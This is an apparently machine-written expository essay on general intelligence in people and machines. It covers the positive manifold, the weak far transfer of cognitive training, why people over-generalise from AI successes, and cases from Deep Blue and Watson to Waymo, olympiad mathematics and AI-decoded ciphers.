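Every correlation is positive, even the one between maths and telling two tones apart. At most 33 boys took part, so the lower figures could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more, but later researchers have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, almost everywhere they have looked. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations in all of them, including some by researchers who said they had found no general ability. When 217 adults in Ecuador took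 11 tests for *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

Because the scores rise and fall together, one number per person, called the general factor or g, can account for much of the variation in all of them. In Carroll's studies it accounted for about 40% of the differences between people's scores, and sometimes more. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, which covers 52,340 people, gives an average of 46%. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a weaker pattern in four short tests that more than 15,000 British volunteers took on a touchscreen. The tests correlated at 0.30 to 0.41, and after correction for age and sex the general factor accounted for about a third of the variation. The remaining variation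 in scores comes from narrower strengths such as a good memory, from skill at the particular test, and from luck on the day.

Spearman claimed much more than this. He thought that whenever two mental activities differ at all, they correlate only because both draw on a single common function. Errors of measurement make correlations look weaker than they are, so he corrected for them. His two measures of hearing, pitch and musical talent, correlated with his measures of intelligence at about 0.56. The hearing measures correlated with each other at 0.40, and the intelligence measures with one another at 0.71. His corrected figure was therefore

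0.56 / √(0.40 × 0.71)

which comes to slightly more than 1, an impossible value for a true correlation. Another method gave him 0.96. He averaged the two, arrived at exactly 1, and concluded that hearing and intelligence have the same common element. Later research does not support anything so tidy. As Deary and colleagues explain, tests of memory correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of speed or reasoning, so there are narrower abilities below the general one.

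Nobody knows what causes the general factor. It could be a real property of each person, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. But Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist, showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 160 processes, or 40% of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.4.

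### What one ability reveals about another

To predict what a person can do, we need to know the size of the correlation but not its cause. A correlation of 0.4 is weaker than people might expect. If scores follow a bell curve and someone does better than 84% of people on one test, the best guess is that they will do better than about 66% on the other, and there is still one chance in three that they will be below average. Spearman noticed that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top in his other work. He pointed out that a correlation allows for such exceptions and can be used to predict how often they will occur.

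Everyday inferences about people are much safer than this because they mostly concern abilities that nearly everyone has. The visitor in Brooks's example is almost certainly right to expect a stranger who gives good directions to know how to pay on the bus, since nearly every adult in the city can do both. Most of what a person takes for granted about a stranger, such as knowing that nobody can eat a Frisbee, is similarly universal. The general factor has little to do with these inferences, because correlations between tests reflect how people differ rather than what they can all do.

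The inference is sound about other people. It is close to certain for abilities that nearly all adults share, and better than a guess for abilities that vary from person to person.

### Practice at one skill seldom improves distant ones

The positive manifold might suggest that practice at one mental task often improves others. Psychologists call this effect transfer, which is near if the tasks are closely related and far if they are not. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice carries over only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. On this theory, learning analytic geometry should help with calculus, but learning Latin sentence structure should not.

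Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are themselves statistical summaries of many experiments. Their data covered 21,968 people. Some had trained their working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds while a person uses it. Others had learned chess or music, or played video games. For each experiment, the researchers calculated an effect size:

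(improvement of the trained group − improvement of the control group) / spread of scores before training

The spread is the standard deviation, which is 15 points on an IQ scale, so an effect of 0.12 would be 1.8 points.

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tests by an average of 0.30, and on distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, by an average of 0.12. Including chess, music and video games did not change the second average.

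Even this small effect may not come from the training. People who spend weeks on a programme meant to sharpen their minds expect to do better afterwards, and may try harder. An active control group, which does some other demanding activity instead, deals with this problem. Journals are also more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and statisticians can estimate how much this inflates the average. Sala and colleagues adjusted for both problems.

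| Training | Effect on distant abilities, all experiments | With active control groups and correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children without learning disabilities | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| All programmes | 0.12 | 0.00 |

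After the same adjustments, the effect of working-memory training on other memory tests was still 0.19.

The chess figure is much less certain than the table suggests. Only nine chess experiments met the researchers' standards, and only three of those had an active control group. Before the correction for publication bias, those three were compatible with anything from a slight harm (−0.15) to a modest benefit (0.25). The evidence on working memory is far stronger, with 70 comparisons against active control groups.

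Other summaries show the benefit shrinking as tasks become less similar to the training, which Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 experiments in which working-memory training had an effect of about 0.8 on the trained task or very similar ones, about 0.3 on other measures of working memory, and below 0.1 on reading comprehension, arithmetic and verbal ability. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, also found that children gained more on a memory test the more it resembled the training.

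### Researchers who do find transfer

Several groups dispute these results. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues reported that one kind of working-memory training raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by 0.24 standard deviations. Sala and colleagues reply that the gain disappears in experiments with active control groups. Au and colleagues later argued that the type of control group makes no real difference. If they are right, the case for adjusting the average gain down to zero is much weaker.

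Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, answer that this later analysis counted some experiments more than once and mixed near transfer with far. They also complain that other researchers call a control group active when its members only fill in questionnaires. One laboratory in Padua, which often used such groups, has reported medium to large benefits for older adults in nearly all its experiments, while other laboratories using the same training found little or no benefit.

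Another objection is that an average hides programmes that work. In 2019, 48 researchers in the field argued that each programme differs from the rest and should produce its own pattern of benefits. Gobet and Sala tested this and found that results varied no more between programmes than chance would produce. That is a good answer for programmes with many experiments, but chess has so few that a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

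The dispute over music is still open. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit. It objects that Sala and Gobet left out near transfer for some of the music experiments but not for those with active control groups, which made the comparison between the two sets unfair.

Even if the optimists are right, the gains are small. Au's effect size of 0.24 would be less than four IQ points, after training designed to produce that gain. But Sala and colleagues overstate their finding when they call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". Their data cover weeks or months of training in one activity, with tests immediately afterwards. They acknowledge that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general ability, and schooling is longer and much broader than a chess course.

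People who are good at one thing therefore tend to be good at others, yet practising one skill does little for very different ones. Sala and colleagues suggest that some people excel in several fields because they learn faster in all of them, not because one field taught them another. A strong chess player may well be better than average at maths, but taking up chess is unlikely to improve a child's maths marks.

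The evidence about people gives us reason to expect wider ability from someone who does one thing well. It doesn't support the idea that improving at one task brings improvement at every other task, which is seldom true even of people. AI models learn differently, so whether it is true of them is a separate question.

### One act and the whole character

People apply the assumption to machines that have neither the abilities all humans share nor the correlations between abilities found in humans. Psychologists and AI researchers have suggested several reasons for this, some much better supported than others.

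One reason people make this assumption is that they readily explain an act by the nature of whoever performed it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) asked students to read essays about Fidel Castro and judge what the writers thought of him. The students tended to believe that the writer of a favourable essay liked Castro, even when they knew the writer had been assigned that side. A caption from a captioning program is rather like an assigned essay. The developers chose the task and prepared the program for it, but an observer sees only the caption and credits the program with whatever abilities a person would need to write it.

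People also let one good quality improve their opinion of the others. Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after he noticed that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed more closely than the qualities themselves plausibly could. In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance and accent more appealing, although both were the same in the two versions.

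In these experiments, people judged other people. The closest evidence on machines is the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which workers treated an AI's abilities as more closely linked than a person's. This could be a halo effect, or it could come from a reasonable belief that a single program has a single level of ability. We can't tell which from this experiment.

### Fluent language

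Until recently, only people wrote in complete sentences and called themselves "I". Chatbots now do both, so their fluency presumably leads people to expect the rest of a human mind. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives a more specific reason. People nearly always find it easier to understand something than to produce it. Someone who can write in French can also read it, and someone who can draw a cat can recognise one. Davis argues that programs often find producing easier than understanding, and that observers who don't know this will overestimate them. His main example is GPT-3, which wrote plausible essays that it could not understand. Current chatbots can usually answer questions about what they have written, so it is now much safer to infer understanding from their writing.

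People respond to fluent programs as if to a person. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) described the reactions to ELIZA, a program he had written in the 1960s that mostly turned the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the urge to see intentions in anything that acts like an agent almost irresistible.

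Fluent language very plausibly leads people to extend the assumption to machines, but these sources don't establish that. Neither the anecdote nor Dennett's opinion shows that fluency makes people expect wider *ability*. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy, and she may not have thought that ELIZA could do anything except talk. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with "Morgan" comes closer, because a human-like presentation led people to hand over more work to the same AI. But the experiment changed several features at once, so we can't tell from it how much language contributed.

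### Human words for parts of programs

Researchers often name parts of their programs after mental abilities. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell quotes his example of a researcher who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The researcher is then assuming what they still have to prove, and McDermott thought the label would mislead them most of all. He recommended calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

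Mitchell finds the same habit in later descriptions of AI. An IBM executive said Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, said it "thought" it would win only towards the end of a match. Engineers who talk like this know they are using shorthand, but their audience may not. Mitchell suspects the shorthand also affects how experts think.

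A related problem comes from what Minsky called "suitcase words", which have many different meanings packed into them. Brooks, who borrowed the term in his 2017 essay, gives the example of "learning", since learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning the tune of a new song. Someone who hears that a program has learned one can easily assume that it can learn the other.

Mitchell argues that machine learning does not resemble human learning, because a person who has really learned something can use it in different contexts. The training experiments suggest that people do this well only when the contexts are similar. "Learning" in Mitchell's sense therefore overstates how broadly people, as well as machines, can apply what they learn.

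The evidence that these words mislead anyone is mostly examples. One of the better ones is the algebra program STUDENT. Bobrow defined "understanding" narrowly, but Minsky told magazine readers that the program understood English without giving that definition. The example doesn't show how many readers expected more of STUDENT as a result, or whether they would have expected less of a program described in plainer words. An experiment could test this by describing the same system to different people in different words.

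### Tests made for people

When a model passes a school examination, people tend to credit it with what a pupil who passed would know. Davis objects that examiners design tests to tell people apart, so they leave out questions that every candidate would answer correctly and take those common abilities for granted. Davis gives the example of programs that could answer an examination question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not a question about whether it is possible to fold a watermelon, which no examiner would bother to ask a pupil.

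Davis also describes a benchmark that allowed the kind of shortcut Mitchell objects to. Researchers used a set of sentence pairs to test whether programs could follow simple logic. Given sentences A and B, a program had to say whether B followed from A, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did fairly well, and people took this as progress towards understanding. Researchers later found that a program could often get the answer from B alone, because the workers who wrote the sentences had used a few simple tricks, such as adding a "not" to make a contradiction. A person taking the test would have read both sentences, so nobody had thought to guard against this.

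The same caution applies to IQ tests. Researchers know that IQ scores predict school results and job performance because they have measured this in large numbers of people. They can't assume the connection holds for machines.

Davis's argument is logically strong, and the sentence pairs show that his worry is realistic. His examples of what programs could not do date from about 2020, and most are no longer true. For instance, he wrote that a program that translates from English to French cannot answer any questions in French, but today's chatbots do both. His argument still holds because it concerns what a test score can prove rather than what machines can do. It does not show how often people who hear about a score draw the wrong conclusion.

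### What is hard for people

The last reason is the belief that tasks which are hard for people must be hard for machines. Someone who believes this and sees a machine do a hard task expects it to do the easy ones too. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox, that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

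Moravec argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for about a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult these tasks are. Minsky thought that people are least aware of what their minds do best and therefore reserve the word "intelligence" for tasks that take conscious effort, such as calculus.

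Experts have made this mistake too. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, as saying that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. This claim leaves out most of perception. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell sees the same error in Ng's rule, although it was a fair guide to recognising objects in photographs, which deep learning had recently made much easier.

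Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment gives direct evidence that this belief affects how people judge machines. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder, but only about half as strongly as they expected this of a person.

Moravec's claim about the machines themselves has weaker support. It rests on striking cases, and nobody sees a paradox in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. The cases also change over time. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but chatbots now hold conversations with more than a billion people.

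## When a machine mastered one task, did wider ability follow?

The strongest form of the generality assumption holds that only a general intelligence could do certain tasks, so doing one of them would prove that a machine had wider ability. People have said this, or something close to it, about chess, common-sense puzzles and driving, and machines now do all three.

### AI-complete tasks

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. An NP-complete problem belongs to a large class of problems, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all the others. Likewise, solving an AI-complete problem would solve the rest of AI.

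Shapiro's 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to whole areas of research, including language, vision, learning and robotics. Its most detailed argument is about language. People have written down, or could write down, nearly everything they know, and a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand ordinary sentences. A program that used a language as well as a native speaker would therefore be a complete intelligent system. The article argues that vision also qualifies if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough.

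The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Computer scientists have proved that certain problems are NP-complete by showing how to convert every other problem in NP into them. Nobody has shown how to convert driving into translation, so calling a task AI-complete is a conjecture that no narrower method will solve it. Shapiro's "broadly enough" also matters, because naming the objects in a photograph requires much less than explaining why someone in it is crying. The full version of a task may need general intelligence even if the version researchers test does not.

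### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They acknowledged that some trick, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg, might play excellent chess and explain nothing about the mind, but they saw no such trick in sight.

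In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

The trick turned out to be search, which Computer History Museum explains in its history of the subject. A program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula. The difficulty is how fast the number of positions grows:

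positions = (choices per turn) ^ (turns ahead)

With 38 choices per turn, looking eight turns ahead means examining about 4.3 trillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning lets the program reject a move once it finds one strong reply, without checking the other replies. This can reduce the effective number of choices to about six, and the total to 1.7 million.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Its software techniques were mostly twenty years old, according to one museum, and it won mainly because its hardware was faster.

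Kasparov read too much into one of Deep Blue's moves. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, the machine made an illogical sacrifice in the first game, the sort of desperate play that Kasparov expected only from a human. He suspected that IBM had cheated, but he worried more that the machine had shown a flash of creativity. One of Deep Blue's engineers explained much later that the program had failed to settle on a best move and picked one at random.

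Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov led to little wider ability. Search was useful for jobs such as planning routes, but it had been before the match too. Deep Blue's own engineers did not call it intelligent, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was. In his 2015 essay, Brooks pointed out that chess programs lacked wider competence even at chess. They could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, so they could not teach anyone.

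Chatbots have the opposite strengths. They can talk about poetry and explain chess moves, but they play much worse than the specialised programs. When Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, and the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200. That is the level of a casual player, while the best chess programs are rated above 3,500. The models in that tournament are now old, and a current chatbot that can run software could run a chess program. But the result shows that a system's general ability can be far above or far below its skill at chess.

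### From *Jeopardy!* to cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful players of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and allusions. Watson seemed to understand what it read, and IBM soon offered it to hospitals as a machine that could read the medical literature and advise on cancer.

Watson first identified the type of answer a clue called for, such as a city or a film. It then searched a large store of text and collected hundreds of candidate answers. More than a hundred small programs scored each candidate, for example by checking whether its dates fitted the clue. A formula based on thousands of old clues combined these scores into one estimate of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer if the estimate was high enough. The show's format helped a great deal. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia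 articles.

Cancer care has no equivalent of Jeopardy!'s archive of past questions with agreed short answers. Two doctors may reasonably treat the same patient differently, and much of the information they need is in notes full of abbreviations. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before it reached clinical use. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained another version partly on invented patients, so its advice tended to reproduce their own preferences. In 2018 the news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described some of that version's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

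In one of the better results, a hospital in Bengaluru found that Watson's advice agreed with its own specialists' decisions in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, though agreement doesn't show that patients would do any better. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. The medical versions had kept mainly the name and a general approach to searching text from the quiz show, and each needed its own data and a long period of work by doctors and engineers.

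### Pronoun puzzles

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big," "it" refers to the suitcase. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example. Hector Levesque, with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, proposed them around 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. They reasoned that a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to, because the two sentences have the same grammar and most of the same words.

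In the first public Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the puzzles right, not much better than guessing. Three years later, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on tens of thousands of similar puzzles and got 90%. RoBERTa could not hold a conversation or solve a page of arithmetic. Davis and Morgenstern later helped write a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that machines had passed it without acquiring general common sense.

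OpenAI's GPT-2 had scored only 71% in 2019, but nobody had fine-tuned it for the puzzles. That made its score better evidence of wider ability than RoBERTa's 90%, because, as the earlier calculation showed, a system built for the task would probably have succeeded even without wider ability. GPT-3 reached almost 90% the next year, again without fine-tuning, and could also translate, summarise and write simple code. Its score calls for some caution because OpenAI found 132 of the 273 puzzles in its training text, though GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the rest.

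An observer in 2019 who expected the puzzles to lead to broader language ability would have been right about what came next, but the fine-tuned RoBERTa was a poor reason to expect it.

### Go, and a method that spread

The approach that had worked for chess did not work well for Go, because a player has around 250 legal moves per turn and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had thought a program that could beat the best players was still about ten years away.

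AlphaGo replaced the formula with neural networks. One learned from about 30 million positions in human games to suggest promising moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate each side's chance of winning. The program still searched ahead, but it used the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

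AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. Its method, however, needed less human help with each new version:

- AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go entirely from playing itself, with no human games.
- AlphaZero (2017) used the same procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, given only the rules. In a thousand games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading program, it won 155 and lost 6.
- MuZero (2019) did without the rules as well. It learned to predict the consequences of its own moves, and the same procedure also worked on 57 Atari video games.

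DeepMind later used versions of this method to find faster ways to multiply grids of numbers and sort short lists, and to compress videos for YouTube. So one success did lead to others, unlike Deep Blue's. But each game needed fresh training and produced a separate network, so the AlphaZero that had mastered Go could not play a legal game of chess. The method also suited a particular sort of problem, in which a program can make millions of attempts and get an exact score for each.

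Even within Go, strong play did not bring all the competence that people would expect. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned in a similar way and plays far better than any human. They found that KataGo often failed to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones, a danger that a human champion would have seen. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 games out of 15.

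### Driving

Brooks thinks that handling odd events on the road requires general abilities, and that finding and solving these cases one at a time takes decades. Driving is therefore a good test of whether a narrow system can do a job that seems to need a general one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes that caused injury, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million miles but only 64 driverless crashes, so the figures for single cities are uncertain. They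 range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin.

Waymo's own analysis, which covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, found a similar reduction in injuries, 82%. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles may not describe the current system. Still, two separate analyses agree, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* supports them with its finding that 48 of 78 serious crashes in seven months happened when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

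A machine can achieve this record without understanding much about the world, because so many human crashes come from drinking, tiredness and inattention. The average is also a poor measure of how the machine handles rare events, because they make up few of the miles.

Waymo's driverless cars had trouble when freeways were blocked. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in other states too. Similar incidents had happened in May, and Sataua reports that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo made changes to prevent it.

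Waymo then issued two recalls. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the second, over a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. A person would have remembered that the officer was still there, but once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle.

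Brooks had this sort of event in mind. On city streets, Waymo has managed without general abilities partly by having its cars stop, or ask a remote worker, when something is unclear. Stopping is less safe on a freeway. In October 2025, a Waymo not approved for freeways entered one by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

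Brooks recommended putting "boxes" around AI systems, meaning limits on where people use them. California's ban is one example. The evidence so far supports him on the rare events, but it also shows that a car can be much safer than a human driver without handling them all. Success at driving has not led to wider ability either. Waymo's cars only drive, and even moving from streets to freeways took years of separate testing.

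### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six very hard problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, general-purpose models scored high enough for gold.

The 2024 systems were specialists. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Using AlphaZero's method, it had tried to prove about a million problems and learned from the attempts that passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry. People translated the contest problems into formal language before the systems worked on them. The systems took up to three days on problems that contestants had to solve in sets of three, with four and a half hours per set.

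In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit.

| | 2024 systems | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
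| Input | Translated by people into formal language | The original questions in English |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of four and a half hours |
| Other uses | Formal mathematics and geometry | Writing, programming, general questions |

Google and OpenAI had both trained their 2025 models heavily on mathematics. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on olympiad questions. OpenAI said that its result came from general-purpose training, not from methods designed for the contest. Unlike chess programs, however, models of this kind could do much else. In September 2025, for example, a version of Deep Think solved ten of the twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest.

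The ability also extended beyond contest problems, which have known answers, to unsolved ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

### Old ciphers

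In 1809 Napoleon had his stepson Eugène send General Marmont a coded letter giving the positions of the French armies. Nobody published a full reading of it for 217 years. In September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer with no codebreaking experience, gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra a poor scan of the letter and a single prompt.

The letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters have several interchangeable signs, so counting which sign occurs most often does not reveal which one stands for "e". Some signs stand for whole French words. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* and Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) report that the model transcribed the signs, then searched the web and found a partial key to 33 of them that a historian had catalogued, perhaps under the wrong general's name.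 Nobody had connected the key with this letter. The model tried it, found that it fitted about a third of the text, and helped build a program to work out the rest.

The job took about six hours of computing, plus a few evenings of Church's time. Church had looked for a cipher whose solution he could check, and historians know roughly what this letter should say because Napoleon's instructions to Eugène survive.

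Other people did the same with other ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times). The remaining ciphers may stay unsolved for years because there is too little text or background material to work from.

This is strong evidence of generality. GPT-6 Astra's training data may well have included other ciphers, but it cannot have included the solution to this one. The model also had to read handwriting, do historical research, write programs and understand nineteenth-century French, and it chose that combination of skills itself. Researchers had been developing specialised codebreaking models for some time, but the wave of solutions came when companies released better general-purpose models.

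### How the sceptics did

Brooks has warned against the generality assumption for longer than most, and his warnings have fared unevenly.

| Brooks's claim | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| 2015: Making chess programs stronger brings machines no closer to a person's competence at chess | Right. The models that can explain moves came from language training |
| 2015: People grossly overestimate what machines will do in the next few decades | Wrong about the models of the 2020s |
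| 2017: Machine learning needs special code and data for each new problem | Right at the time, out of date by about 2020 |
| 2024: Large language models cannot reason at all | Wrong |
| 2024: Rare events on the road call for abilities unrelated to driving | Largely right so far, though the cars are safer than people on average |

He was usually right about existing systems and wrong when he applied the same judgment to later ones. In 2015 he said that expecting much more from AI was like seeing a better car engine and expecting a spaceship. Deep learning, the method he was discussing, led to general-purpose models within about five years.

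In 2024 Brooks said that calling what language models do "reasoning" leads to gross failures in predicting how well they will work. On mathematics, though, the people who denied that models could reason made the worse predictions. Brooks might reply that the models still do not reason as people do, but that would not support his claim about prediction.

Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that AI succeeds because people do the hard part, turning a messy problem into a simple computation. This describes Deep Blue well, since its designers had reduced chess to searching a tree. Roitblat also claims that current models cannot switch strategy unless someone has designed both strategies into them, and that they cannot solve problems that call for a new insight and have no known answer. The cipher is evidence against the first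 claim, and the open mathematics problems are evidence against the second. He is still right, as a matter of logic, that success at a task does not show how the system did it.

Todd's review, published in October 2026, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Professional-standard forecasters and the public had expected the least progress, AI researchers somewhat more, and company leaders slightly too much. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure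 fantasy".

One reason Todd gave for his mistake was that he had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He therefore expected success on the benchmark to be a weaker sign of research ability than it was. He put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The review is weaker evidence of generality across unrelated fields. Many of its questions concern mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer and where companies have concentrated their training. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right. Eighteen months is also a short period in a field where enthusiasts were wrong for decades. In 1958 Simon and Newell said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and that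 a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It was nearly forty years before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in how much of the work somebody had done specially for the task.

| Task | System | Built or tuned for the task? | Could the same trained system do very different tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue | Yes | No |
| *Jeopardy!* | Watson | Yes | No |
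| Pronoun puzzles | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Yes | No |
| Pronoun puzzles | GPT-3 | No | Yes, often badly |
| Go | AlphaGo | Yes | No, but the method worked elsewhere after new training |
| Driving | Waymo | Yes | No |
| Olympiad, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | No |
| Olympiad, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model | Partly | Yes |
| Ciphers | GPT-6 Astra | Apparently not | Yes |

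Neither the difficulty of a task nor a system's skill at it shows whether the system can do other tasks. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world but could only play chess, while GPT-3 was mediocre at most things but could attempt nearly anything that people do in writing.

Earlier models in the same line as those that won gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad could already write, translate and program while they were still poor at mathematics. Their range came from training on text about nearly every subject, and mastery of particular tasks came later. Wider ability therefore did not follow from mastering the olympiad, although success there was a good sign of what the models would soon do in mathematical research.

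These are a few famous cases, and the general-purpose systems are all recent, so better hardware and larger budgets could explain part of the difference. AlphaProof is a useful comparison because the same company tested it on the same contest as Deep Think at nearly the same time, and it was still narrow.

The claim that only a general intelligence could do a task proved false for chess, and a model with little other ability solved the pronoun puzzles. Shapiro's argument about language has held up much better. Training a system to predict what people write, on any subject, produced one that can attempt most intellectual work, for roughly the reason Shapiro gave: people have put most of what they know into words. Such training has helped less with robotics, which Shapiro also called AI-complete. Waymo's cars, for example, learned to drive from cameras, radar, laser sensors and millions of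 miles on the road.

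## How did a field that set out to build general intelligence come to work on single tasks?

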